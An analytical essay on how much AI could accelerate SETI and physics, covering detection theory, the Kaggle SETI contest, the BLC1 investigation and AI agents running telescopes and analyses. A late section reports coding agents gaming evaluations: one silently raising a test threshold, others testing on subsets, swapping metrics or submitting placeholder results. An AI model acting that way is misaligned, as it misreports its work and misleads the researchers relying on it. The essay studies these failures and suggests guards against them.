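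titotal (2023), in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, replied that too many theories fit the same few frames. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. Two apples falling side by side even seem to count against Newton's law that masses attract each other, because they do not visibly move together. By that law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move little more than a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of this because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder.

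Once the AI has established that the apple accelerates steadily, more frames would add almost no information. Choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories requires much more precise evidence, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal also points out that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that simulated neither theory of gravity.

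Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that the basic laws of physics might fit into a kilobyte, while a few images hold megabytes. But most of those megabytes describe things like the apple's colour and the lighting, and a full explanation of the images would also have to cover the camera and the planet. A better reply is that Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity. The spaceship example supports his claim. Einstein started from the idea that a person in a closed, accelerating lift could not tell the acceleration from gravity, so the ambiguity titotal describes is itself a clue to the theory.

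Bayes' rule, which gives the odds between two theories A and B after seeing some data, shows why both writers have a point:

odds after = odds before × P(data if A is true) / P(data if B is true).

If both theories predict the frames equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however long anyone thinks. A better mind can come up with theory B and better judge how plausible it was to begin with, but it cannot make the frames favour one theory over the other. Yudkowsky is therefore probably right that a superintelligence could propose theories from very little data, and titotal is right that it often could not confirm them. SETI requires both proposing and confirming theories, since a possible signal counts as a discovery only after astronomers have ruled out other explanations.

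Researchers have begun to try a version of this test on real AI. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Zhang 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes some early attempts. One model, trained on texts from before 1900, suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena. Another model, meant to know nothing from after 1930, sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly because some of its sources were misdated or contaminated with later material. Independent researchers led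 both projects, so these failures are weak evidence about the best current models, let alone a superintelligence.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein had too few observations to arrive at general relativity by generalising from them, and instead made a leap to new premises that language models cannot make. If this is right, it counts against today's models but supports Yudkowsky's view that a good enough mind can get a theory from very little data.

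### Prediction and experiment

Some questions remain hard even when the theory is known. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) discusses weather forecasting, where small errors in the starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. If errors doubled every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead would require starting measurements 32 times as accurate, which a superintelligence could not get by thinking.

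However, Sotala doubts that humans are close to such limits. In a tournament on world events, the best forecasters often had no special knowledge of the subject, yet they were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. An AI that could keep track of many more causes at once might do even better.

An advanced AI might learn a great deal without running experiments. People need feedback to become experts, but they can get it from records. Chess players, for example, improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move and then looking it up. Sotala thinks an AI could master mathematics and software security largely from existing material, but that physics would probably need new experiments.

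Engineers can identify many sources of interference in SETI recordings, so an AI could check its guesses about interference against known examples. It could not check its guesses about alien signals this way, because none has been confirmed. An AI could therefore probably learn to recognise human transmitters from the archive much better than alien ones.

### The best possible detector

For one kind of search, mathematicians have proved that extra intelligence would not help at all. Suppose astronomers know exactly what a signal looks like, as a series of values s₁, s₂ and so on, and want to know whether it is present in their measurements x₁, x₂ and so on. Suppose also that the noise in each measurement is independent and Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve. A matched filter multiplies each measurement by the value expected there and adds up the results:

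T = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ.

It reports a detection if T is above a chosen threshold.

Yan, Avagyan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks*, give a short proof that no other method can do better. By a result called the Neyman–Pearson theorem, the best detector for any given rate of false alarms is one that uses the likelihood ratio. This is how many times more probable the measurements are if the signal is present than if there is only noise. Here it equals

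exp((T − E/2) / σ²),

where E is the sum of the squares of the signal's values and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The ratio rises whenever T rises, so setting a threshold for T amounts to setting one for the likelihood ratio. At the same rate of false alarms, a superintelligence would find no more of these signals than a few lines of code would.

The remaining way to find fainter signals is to collect more data. The radiometer equation gives the rate of improvement for a program that adds up the power in a frequency channel:

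ΔP = P / √(B × t).

P is the average noise power in the channel, ΔP is the random variation that remains after averaging, B is the channel's width in hertz and t is the observing time in seconds. Breakthrough Listen's channels are 2.79 hertz wide, so in a five-minute scan B × t is about 837 and the noise varies by about 3.5%. A signal ten times as strong as this variation adds 35% to the power in its channel.

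| Observing time | Random variation in the noise | Weakest signal at ten times the variation | Distance at which the same transmitter is detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.5% | 35% | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 1.7% | 17% | 1.4 times as far |
| 8 hours 20 minutes | 0.35% | 3.5% | 3.2 times as far |
| 35 days | 0.035% | 0.35% | 10 times as far |

Detecting a signal a tenth as strong therefore takes a hundred times as long. A better program can improve on these figures only if the signal has structure that is lost when power is added up. For example, the waves of a perfectly steady tone stay in step throughout a scan. A program that followed them for the full five minutes could, by a rough calculation, detect a tone about seven times fainter than the signal in the table's first row. It would have to try an enormous number of frequencies and drift rates, and it would need raw recordings,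 most of which astronomers have deleted.

### Signals of unknown shape

Intelligence is more useful when nobody knows the signal's exact shape. With no information about the shape, the simplest choice is an energy detector, which adds up everything the receiver picks up and reports a detection if the total is high enough. Most searches fall between this case and that of the matched filter, where the shape is known exactly.

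*On the Ability of Deep Learning to Detect Signals with Unknown Parameters* (Anders, Kothari and Buehrer, 2025) tested how far machine learning could improve on simple methods. The researchers trained a neural network and a simpler classifier to find three types of simulated signal in Gaussian noise, allowing one false alarm in every hundred tests. For a pure tone, the network did better than the classifier and detected signals about half as strong as those a standard frequency search could detect, probably because the training tones all lay in a narrow range of frequencies, which the network could learn and the standard search did not use. For a simple digital signal, the network barely beat an energy detector, and for a more complex one, neither the network nor the classifier beat the energy detector. Larger networks might do better, but none could beat a matched filter, which uses the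 exact form of the signal.

Another approach is to run a separate matched filter for every shape the signal might have. Each extra shape gives random noise another chance to look like a signal, so the detection threshold has to rise. In pure noise, a matched filter's scaled output follows the same bell curve for every shape, as *Bayesian Methods for Joint Exoplanet Transit Detection and Systematic Noise Characterization* (2020) explains. This makes the required threshold easy to calculate. A threshold of about 6.7 standard deviations gives one expected false alarm in 10¹¹ independent tests, and a threshold of about 7.9 gives one in 10¹⁵.

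The smaller number is roughly how many snippets Pardo and colleagues searched. Testing each snippet for 10,000 different shapes would bring the total number of tests to 10¹⁵. A signal would then have to be about 18% stronger to be detected, which would reduce the volume of space searched by about a fifth. But the search would also find signals that the old shapes fitted badly. If the best old shape recovered only half of a signal's strength, an exact match would double the recovered strength, easily outweighing the higher threshold.

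The amount of computing needed would be much greater. If each extra shape took as much work as Pardo's original analysis, which used hundreds of thousands of processor hours, 10,000 shapes would take billions. A million processors would need about four months to complete three billion hours of work. A superintelligence could help by finding faster algorithms and by choosing shapes that a transmitter might plausibly produce. Testing every conceivable shape would not work, because any stretch of random noise matches some shape perfectly.

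Real interference makes this calculation too optimistic. In pure noise, even 10¹⁵ tests should almost never produce a false alarm at turboSETI's usual threshold of ten standard deviations. Yet the Parkes search for signals from eclipsing planets produced nearly two million hits from 12.5 hours of observing. Raising the threshold helps little, because interference can be far stronger than any signal astronomers hope to find. A program that looks for 10,000 times as many shapes will also match many more kinds of interference.

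A better model of the background can recover some of the loss. *Everything you always wanted to know about matched filters* (2021) shows that when noise is not Gaussian, the best detector for a weak signal first adjusts each measurement according to how the noise behaves. For example, if the noise has frequent spikes, the detector shrinks the largest values so that they don't dominate the total.

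A neural network can learn such adjustments from data. Yan and colleagues showed that a set of matched filters is mathematically equivalent to a particular neural network. They trained that network further and tested it on real noise from LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, with artificial signals added. It clearly outperformed the original filters, but only at false-alarm rates above about one in 20,000 tests. At that rate, a search with 10¹¹ tests would produce about five million false alarms, so the result does not show that a network would do better in a search as large as Pardo's.

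### Overlooked, ambiguous and unrecorded information

How much a superintelligence could learn from an archive therefore depends on why people have not learned more from it already. Sometimes existing methods miss information that the archive contains. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems absent from its training data. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied nonsensical laws of gravity that differed from one part of the data to another.

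Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got much better results on simulated orbits by building in some general assumptions. They made the network treat nearby positions as similar, trained it to tolerate small errors, and let it see only the most recent positions. The network then developed an internal representation of Newton's force. When they let it see a longer history, it fitted ellipses to the orbits instead, as Kepler had. The orbits contained the information needed for Newton's law in both cases, but the network found it only with suitable assumptions. Those assumptions were easier to choose because Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for. A superintelligence would have to choose well without knowing the answer. It could save the most time where existing data contain information that people have overlooked. A neural network did this on a smaller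 scale when it found fast radio bursts in old Green Bank recordings.

In other cases the data are ambiguous. The original recordings of the eight signals that Ma and colleagues found could be explained by either distant transmitters or unusual interference. A superintelligence could look for other recordings that would settle the matter, much as astronomers found lookalikes of the signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri. The search could be very quick, but if no such recording existed, astronomers would have to observe again.

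Some information was never recorded. Enriquez and colleagues planned to point the telescope at each of their 692 stars for 15 minutes, about 1/35,000 of a year. If a transmitter near one of those stars was active only at other times, no analysis of their recordings could reveal it.

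## Telling a real signal from interference

Because no alien signal has been confirmed, researchers train and test their detectors largely on signals they have invented. Pardo and colleagues point out that the best guess is that a real alien signal would resemble the human transmissions astronomers have to distinguish it from.

An injection test covers only the kinds of signal that researchers thought to include. Croft notes that Setigen, the program Breakthrough Listen uses to create artificial signals, is designed mainly for narrowband ones. The test can also go wrong if the artificial signals differ from real ones in a detail their makers overlooked.

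### The Kaggle competition

In 2021 Breakthrough Listen held a public contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. According to HeroX's *SETI Breakthrough Listen*, a copy of the contest's description, the organisers hid simulated signals, or "needles", in snippets of recordings from the Green Bank Telescope. Each snippet covered three ON scans and three OFF scans, and the needles appeared only in the ON scans. Competitors received 60,000 labelled snippets for training and had to rank about 40,000 others by how likely they were to contain a needle. The score was the probability that a model ranked a snippet with a needle above one without, so guessing would earn 0.5. More than 750 teams entered.

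*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes two ways the contest data leaked the answers. The organisers had processed the snippets with needles separately from those without, so the files' timestamps revealed which were which. The program that added the needles also stored numbers at lower precision than the telescope data, which changed the average and spread of the values in each snippet slightly, but enough to separate the two groups. Competitors could get a perfect score without looking for a signal, and the organisers had to restart the contest with new data.

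The winning entry then scored 0.968, far ahead of the second (0.812) and the tenth (0.798). *SETIまとめ* (start, 2021), a set of Japanese slides about the top entries, attributes the lead to two tricks. The winners noticed S-shaped needles in the test data that were missing from the training data, and added similar ones to their own training set. They also found that several snippets shared the same background. After some rescaling, they could subtract one snippet from another to remove the background and leave only the needle. Although start is unsure of the details, Croft confirms that the winners exploited the way the organisers had injected the signals.

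The subtraction would be useless at a telescope, because nobody has a second copy of a real recording without the signal. The other teams' scores of about 0.8 are probably a better guide to how well these methods detect signals. A more capable AI would probably be better at finding such shortcuts, so researchers would have to check its test results more carefully.

### One detector and 15,000 injections

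In *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, independent researcher Imran (2026) tested how a detector trained on the relaunched Kaggle data responds to unfamiliar signals. The detector was a public baseline program from the contest that uses an image-recognition network. Like many entries, it used only the ON scans. Imran trained the network once and then froze it, so that no later result could come from a change in the network. It scored 0.8545 on contest data held back from training.

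Imran set the detection threshold so that 1% of snippets without a needle would exceed it. At that threshold, the detector found 663 of 1,200 needles, a recall of about 55%. A 1% false alarm rate is high for a real search, because it would produce more than a million false alarms on the 115 million snippets that Ma and colleagues searched.

Imran then added ten shapes to 300 real backgrounds at five brightness levels, making 15,000 injections. The brightness ranged from 0.25 to 4 times the typical variation in the noise. Five of the shapes appeared only in the ON scans, like a signal from a star, and five appeared in all six scans, like interference.

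| Shape | Injected as | Highest share flagged | Share flagged at brightness 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep straight line (drifts 60 channels per scan) | Signal | 41.0%, at brightness 0.5 | 2.0% |
| Curve | Signal | 53.3%, at brightness 0.5 | 1.7% |
| S-shape | Signal | 90.0%, at brightness 4 | 90.0% |
| Pulsed line | Signal | About 1% | About 1% |
| Burst that sweeps across frequencies | Signal | About 1% | About 1% |
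| Steep straight line (drifts 45 channels per scan) | Interference | 62.7%, at brightness 0.5 | 2.0% |
| Line without drift, parallel lines, intermittent line, or broad burst | Interference | About 1% | About 1% |

The detector missed almost all pulsed lines and sweeping bursts, however bright they were. It also got worse at finding some signals as they became brighter. In a separate test with 100 injections at each brightness level, its recall for the familiar kind of signal fell from 0.590 at brightness 0.5 to 0.090 at brightness 4.

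Imran could not explain this fall, but suggests two possible causes. The detector may have learned that very bright lines are usually interference. Alternatively, the test itself may have caused part of the fall. The contest's organisers rescaled each snippet after adding a needle, so a bright needle made its background look fainter. Imran added signals to already rescaled snippets and did not rescale them again, so the bright injections may have looked unlike anything in the training data. If so, the injection method has distorted the results again, this time by making the detector look worse.

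A simpler explanation for the 62.7% is that, without the OFF scans, the detector cannot distinguish a star's signal from a nearby transmitter's when both appear as lines of the same shape. It must have rejected the other four kinds of interference by their appearance alone.

Imran tried to restore the missing check with a filter. For each flagged snippet, the filter averaged every frequency channel over the ON scans and over the OFF scans, and rejected the snippet if the largest difference between the two averages was too small. This cut the false alarms for the steep line from 62.7% to 0.7%, but the filter was rejecting nearly everything. Over all shapes and brightness levels, it kept only 25 of the 1,775 genuine detections (1.4%) and 6 of the 502 false ones (1.2%). This happened mainly because averaging over time smears a drifting signal. A line that crosses 60 channels leaves only about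 5% of its brightness in each. Imran had decided beforehand that the filter could lower recall by at most ten percentage points, so he counted it as a failure.

The study covers one public baseline, one training run and one filter. The 62.7% does not apply to several research programs, including those of Ma and of Pardo, because they compare the ON and OFF scans. A filter that followed the signal's slanted path, as turboSETI does, might also have worked much better. The missed shapes are more relevant to other detectors, because the OFF scans would not help a network that had never learned to recognise a pulsed signal. Adding pulsed signals to the training data might not be enough, because Imran's analysis suggests that the network did respond to the pulsed lines but treated parts of them as evidence against a detection.

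### The investigation of BLC1

In 2019 the Parkes telescope recorded a signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri that shows how astronomers check a candidate. They called it BLC1, for Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1. *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, Price and colleagues, 2021) describes a search of 26 hours of observations made mainly to study flares on the star. turboSETI produced 4,172,702 hits. Of these, 5,160 appeared in more than one ON scan and in none of the OFF scans between them, and only BLC1 survived further filtering and inspection by eye. It was at 982 megahertz and appeared in five half-hour scans over about five hours, which is too long for a passing aircraft or a satellite in low orbit.

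Sheikh and colleagues first checked the simplest explanations. The equipment had worked normally, and Australia had no registered transmitter at that frequency. The team also checked temperature records, staff chat logs and whether the telescope had been pointing towards the visitor centre, according to *The blc1 signal is not alien*, an account by the researcher who led the analysis. None of these checks explained the signal.

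The OFF scans were a possible weakness because they lasted only five minutes, compared with 30 for the ON scans, and pointed at bright radio sources. The same signal would have stood out about a third as much in them. It should still have been detectable, but the team found no clear trace of it. They also found that its drift didn't match what they expected from cars, aircraft, satellites, space probes or reflections from an asteroid that had passed Earth four days earlier.

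The team answered the question by looking for similar signals. In about 7,000 other Parkes recordings and the rest of the Proxima Centauri campaign, they found five fainter signals that resembled BLC1, at the same frequency but on different days. At least three of them also appeared in OFF scans. The team then searched the original recording for hits at other frequencies with the same ratio of drift to frequency as BLC1. They found 111, of which 36 had very similar shapes. Another 27 were mirror images, drifting the opposite way. All of these lookalikes appeared in OFF scans and were therefore interference.

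BLC1 was separated from three of the lookalikes by multiples of 2.000004 megahertz, which pointed to an electronic clock. When electronic circuits mix two signals, they can create weaker copies at other frequencies. BLC1 was probably one of these copies, and its strength happened to rise and fall as the telescope moved.

The dates come from the papers, Scientific American's *Alien Hunters Discover Mysterious Signal from Proxima Centauri*, and Breakthrough Initiatives' *Breakthrough Listen Releases Analysis of Previously Detected Signal* (2021).

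| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2019 | Parkes records the signal |
| June 2020 | Shane Smith, a student intern, starts searching the data |
| Late October 2020 | Smith notices BLC1 |
| 19–30 November 2020 | Astronomers observe the star again on three days |
| 18 December 2020 | The Guardian reports leaked news of the signal |
| 29 April – 3 May 2021 | Astronomers repeat the original observations |
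| 25 October 2021 | Breakthrough Initiatives announces that BLC1 was probably interference |

It took 18 months to notice the signal and another 12 to publish the explanation, although the team must have reached its conclusion some time before the papers came out. Much of the evidence was available from the start, because turboSETI had listed the 111 hits at other frequencies before discarding them for appearing in OFF scans. An AI that searched the recording as soon as it arrived and compared each candidate with the discarded hits might have dismissed BLC1 within days. That would be a compression factor in the hundreds for ruling out a signal, though not for confirming one.

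### Which checks AI could speed up

Sheikh and colleagues turned their investigation into a ten-step checklist. The first nine steps use existing information, such as equipment logs, lists of transmitters and old recordings. The tenth is to observe the target again with the same instrument and with others. A capable AI could plausibly finish the first nine in days or less.

Some of this work can already be automated. Croft describes a reverse search for spectrograms, which works like a reverse image search. A neural network reduces each signal to a short list of numbers, and the program retrieves the archived signals with the most similar numbers. Croft thinks this search would have shortened the checking of BLC1. To find all the lookalikes, though, it would have had to count a mirror image as a match.

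Breakthrough Listen is also testing whether language models that can interpret images could take over some of the inspection. In its SETI Bench project, models classify candidate signals from plots and explain their answers. In early examples, they correctly rejected interference that was visible in both the ON and OFF scans. This would save people many hours on ordinary false alarms, but it would not have been enough for BLC1, which had passed inspection by eye and looked suspicious only when compared with other signals. The team is measuring the models' recall with injected signals, so the results will have the same limits as other injection tests.

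These tools are better at dismissing signals than at confirming them. One convincing lookalike in an OFF scan can show that a candidate is interference. If a search finds no lookalikes, the candidate may still come from a human transmitter whose signals aren't in the archive.

Ruling out interference usually takes more telescope time, preferably at two sites at once, since a transmitter near one telescope is unlikely to affect another on a different continent. Sheikh and colleagues suggest using Parkes and MeerKAT, which could both observe Proxima Centauri for about four and a half hours at a time. MacMahon and Czech describe a search that already used two sites at once, with radio stations in Ireland and Sweden. Even if a signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri had been genuine, astronomers would have needed more observations to locate its source, because Parkes's field of view contained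 at least 22,000 other known objects.

### The cost of checking an answer

A simple model shows how the cost of checking limits compression. Suppose it takes a time g to find a candidate and a time v to check it, and that a share q of candidates turn out to be genuine. If researchers work on one candidate at a time, the average time per confirmed result is

(g + v) / q.

If AI made finding candidates instant but changed neither v nor q, research would speed up by a factor of 1 + g/v. The speedup is therefore greatest when an answer is hard to find but easy to check.

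Mathematical proofs can fit this description very well. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, whether a person or an AI produced it. If a proof takes a year to find and an hour to check, the factor could reach almost 9,000. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove, but fast checking is probably one reason AI has produced results in mathematics so quickly.

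If a signal takes six months to find in an archive and another six to observe again, speeding up the archive search can at most halve the total time. If the signal never recurs, it may be impossible to finish checking it. The Wow! signal has been unresolved since 1977 for this reason, and BLC1 could have been too if the team had found no lookalikes. Failing to observe a signal again does not show that it was interference, because the transmitter may be intermittent.

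AI can also help by raising q, so that astronomers waste less telescope time on false candidates, though they would still have to observe the good ones. The SETI@home team began re-observing its 100 best candidates with the FAST telescope in July 2025, and had not yet analysed the results when Lake County News reported on the project.

An injection test takes few resources to run, so an AI could use millions of them to improve a detector. But the Kaggle contest showed that an AI may get better at passing these tests without getting better at finding signals in the sky.

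### After a claimed detection

Breakthrough Listen would probably put a new candidate through the checklist before claiming a discovery. A declaration of principles that the International Academy of Astronautics adopted in 1989 similarly asked discoverers to verify a signal and let other observers try to confirm it before announcing it. But BLC1 reached the newspapers about two months after Smith noticed it, before the checks were finished.

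Researchers can use the Rio Scale, which runs from 0 to 10, to tell the public how seriously to take a claim. Sheikh and colleagues calculated a probability of 1 in 100,000 that the signal BLC1 came from another star, which gave it a score of 0. They found the scale too coarse for signals like it, which deserve investigation but are almost certainly interference.

The time needed for confirmation would depend mostly on the signal. If it were strong and steady, astronomers could look for it again immediately, and a second observatory might confirm it within days. Linking it to a particular planet could take longer. One of Proxima Centauri's planets has an 11.2-day orbit, so astronomers would need to watch for at least that long to see a full cycle in the signal's drift. For a planet with an orbit as long as Earth's, they would need at least a year. An intermittent signal could take many years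 to confirm, or remain unconfirmed.

Confirming that a signal is artificial would not show whether it contains a message. *Teaching Machines to Recognize a Message From the Stars* (Blue Marble Space, 2026) describes a proposal by John Elliott, who coordinates a University of St Andrews research group on the aftermath of a detection. He would compare a signal's structure with human languages, dolphin whistles and languages invented by robots, with AI doing much of the analysis. BLC1 seemed to be a single tone, so it offered no structure to compare. Its spectrograms also had time steps of about 17 seconds, which would have hidden any faster changes in brightness. If BLC1 had been a real transmission with a message in those changes, astronomers would have had to receive it again and record it in more detail to read the message.

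## Letting AI design the methods and run the instruments

In the searches described so far, people chose what to look for, built the filter and decided where to point the telescope, and AI did some of the sifting. Much of the time was spent waiting for someone to take the next step. Nobody noticed BLC1 for 18 months, and astronomers took more than five years to look again at the stars behind Ma's eight signals. An AI that ran the whole process could remove most of these waits, even if it were no better than people at any single step.

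### The agents at the Allen Telescope Array

In October 2026, Porter announced that AI agents at the Allen Telescope Array could carry out an observation from a single request in plain language. Agents are AI models that use software tools over many steps. At the array they work through a program called Nexus, which keeps track of the antennas, the computers and the processing software. An agent can steer and calibrate the telescope, run detection models on the incoming data, and rewrite part of the signal processing when a researcher tells it to. The system can process up to 2.4 terabits of data a second in memory, so it doesn't need to store a full recording first.

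Croft, who works on Breakthrough Listen, still calls these agents prototypes, but Nexus has advanced quickly. Slides from a 2024 GNU Radio event listed it as a future component.

As evidence that the system works, Porter cites the first real-time detection of a pulsar by AI, in the Crab Nebula. Slides on the website of ASTRON (2025), the Dutch radio astronomy institute, date what is probably the same detection to 10 February 2025, about 20 months before the announcement. The slides show the processing steps from the antennas to a detection model, and none of the steps involves an agent. The detection is therefore evidence that the real-time burst detector works, but not that the agents do. Porter and Croft both describe agents that carry out observations someone has asked for, and neither reports an agent that decided what to look for.

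*Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments* (2025) describes an AI agent at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California. Given a request in plain language, the agent makes a plan, finds the relevant controls and past data, writes the scripts, runs the experiment and analyses the results. In one typical task it cut the preparation time about a hundredfold, even compared with an expert on the machine. But if preparation and measurement each took two hours, speeding up only the preparation would cut the whole job from four hours to just over two.

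### One research cycle

An AI could propose a new kind of signal, write a program to find it, test the program, search the archive and then request telescope time.

An AI might propose searching for narrow tones that are on only a quarter of the time, in bursts of about a minute. turboSETI adds up the power over a whole scan, so it also collects noise while such a tone is off. In a program that added up only the bursts, the random variation in the noise would be half as large, which would double the signal-to-noise ratio. The program could detect transmitters half as strong, or equally strong ones in 2.8 times the volume of space. But it would have to try many possible timings, which would raise the detection threshold slightly.

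Current models can easily suggest signals like this, but they may be poor at judging which are worth pursuing. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents asked for new physics problems dwelt on details that people would find uninteresting. The researchers also found agents bad at switching to a related, easier problem when the original was too hard. These are impressions from experience, and the researchers did not measure either weakness.

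AI is much better at writing the search program. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, Inguglia (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the same instructions for a search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. Each agent had to measure the noise in simulated data, build a set of expected signal shapes, add 100 artificial signals and look for them with matched filters. Each built about 3,400 shapes and found all 100 signals. Claude Code took 3.4 minutes and Codex took 16, and both fixed three mistakes in the instructions. Both agents produced working code, but the signals were extremely strong, so the test showed little about whether the search could detect weak ones.

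In that experiment, a person had specified the method. Inguglia also mentions a more ambitious system, Evo-MCTS, which uses a language model to propose detection algorithms and tests each one on a standard set of simulated data. This is already close to an AI that invents its own filters.

Testing the program and searching the archive need only computers, and with enough of them would take about two weeks.

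AI can also schedule observations. The University of Chicago's *First AI-driven telescope goes stargazing* (2026) describes a system that planned observations for the four-metre Blanco telescope in Chile and revised the plan as the weather changed. According to Universe Today's *The Telescope That Points Itself*, researchers trained it to predict, from records of an earlier survey, where astronomers would point next. It ran two observing campaigns in 2026. Because it learned to imitate experienced observers, it is better suited to using a night well than to judging whether an unfamiliar kind of search is worth the telescope time.

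How much AI speeds up the whole cycle depends mainly on access to a telescope. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) collected physicists' own research projects, which had taken 270 days on average. Suppose astronomers on a SETI project take that long to reach the request for telescope time, then wait 180 days to observe. If an AI did the 270 days' work in two weeks but waited just as long for the telescope, the cycle would shrink from 450 days to 194, a compression factor of 2.3. At the Allen Telescope Array, which the SETI Institute runs, an agent might be able to observe the next day. If the astronomers and the AI each waited only one day, the factor would be 18.

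### Set problems and whole projects

Those factors assume the AI does the work correctly. It usually does when someone else has set the problem. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49 of them, at an average cost of $2.33. In several cases the researchers first marked its answer wrong, then found that the expert had made the mistake.

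The one problem the agent missed gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. None of the other four agents solved it either. Astronomers must also work back from data to a cause when they examine a candidate signal, but a single problem that depended partly on a play on words is weak evidence of a general failing.

The same model did far worse on the 56 projects that You and colleagues collected. Their test starts earlier in the research, with a short brief like one a supervisor might give. The agent then has to read the literature, choose a method, carry out the work and write a paper. GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2% of its attempts. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got all the numbers right in 45.8% of its attempts, but also met the other essential requirements in only 27.4%.

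Physicists who read GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts found few mistakes in the physics itself. The most common faults were a lack of rigour (48% of failures), poor judgement about what mattered (34%) and weak use of earlier research (27%). Agents often checked a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. An AI would make this mistake in SETI if it tested a search program only on signals that fitted its own idea of what aliens would send.

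You et al. found that the graders had wrongly failed nine of GPT-6 Astra's 168 attempts, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) found broken evaluations in other leading physics benchmarks. The true pass rates are therefore probably somewhat higher, but still far below the 98% for set problems.

A low pass rate matters because someone has to find the good results. The physicists had spent more than 8,000 hours on the original projects, or about 140 hours per project. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each AI-written paper and 27.4% were sound, each sound paper would take about 146 hours of checking, so the AI would save the experts no work. It could still save calendar time, because many experts could check papers at once. A more reliable AI would save both work and calendar time.

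Astrophysics should be one of the easier sciences to automate, because much of it consists of analysing existing data. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan et al., October 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce results from 20 astrophysics papers, and the best model scored 22%. This result is too old to be a good guide to current models.

Later work suggests that the papers are part of the problem. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, found that 11 of 13 astronomy papers in *Nature* left out some choice that a reader would need to reproduce the result. They examined one further paper in detail, about a group of ancient stars around the centre of the Milky Way. That paper left three choices open, which allowed 12 reasonable analyses. The agents ran all 12 and got values between 7,000 and 11,500 light-years for the spread of the stars. Only one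 matched the published figure of about 8,800. It used a correction that the paper mentioned, but the agents had not realised that the correction affected this result.

An AI can try every reasonable version of an analysis, which people seldom have time to do. But a new search would have no published figure to show which version was right.

### Optimising the test instead of the discovery

An AI that both designs a search and tests it can improve the score without improving the search. This happened on a small scale when Inguglia repeated the experiment with fainter signals. The instructions specified signal-to-noise ratios between 7 and 50, and a signal counted as detected above 8. Claude Code raised the minimum to 8 without reporting the change, and recovered all 100 signals. Codex kept the minimum at 7 and missed one.

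The scores differed by only one percentage point, but such a change could matter much more in SETI. If equally powerful transmitters were spread evenly through space, about 18% of the signals with a signal-to-noise ratio above 7 would fall between 7 and 8. A search that missed all of these weaker signals could still score 100% recall on a test that left them out.

Islam, Wadekar and Zhou (2026), in *gwBenchmarks*, found more serious cases in a set of eight gravitational-wave tasks. One agent checked its model on 20 examples and another on 64, instead of the full set. Several agents replaced the required error measure, and two produced dummy models or placeholder results. The instructions required at least 20 approaches to each task, and in 32 of 87 records the agent stopped at exactly 20. Most of the AI models tested were older than the leaders in You's test, so newer ones may cheat less,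 or cheat in ways that are harder to spot.

Islam and colleagues guard against this by scoring the work with a separate program, which the agents can read but not change. In one task, the agents had to choose a compact set of signal shapes to cover a whole range of possible signals, and the program measured the coverage on hidden examples. The best agent's set was more than twice as large as the reference set for the same coverage. A SETI search for unfamiliar signals would need similarly compact sets.

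Hidden examples also protect against luck. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 search programs, all with a true recall of 80%, and tests them on the same 1,000 injected signals. If their errors are independent, the luckiest program will score about 84%. On a fresh set of signals, its expected score falls back to 80%. The winners of the Kaggle contest exploited quirks in how its examples were made. To keep an AI from doing the same, a separate group could make the fresh signals with different software. Croft also recommends testing on recordings from telescopes, dates and interference conditions that the training data did not include.

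His other safeguard, keeping a sample of rejected data, can expose a program that routinely throws signals away, but it would almost certainly miss a single lost signal. Ma's system rejected nearly all of its 115 million snippets. If astronomers had inspected 3,000 of the rejected ones at random and found no signals, they could have been 95% confident that signals made up no more than 0.1% of the total, which is still about 115,000 snippets.

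### Designing and controlling instruments

AI has also begun to design scientific instruments. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) used an algorithm to search simulated arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts. The algorithm found unfamiliar designs that could increase the volume of space a detector can observe by up to 50 times.

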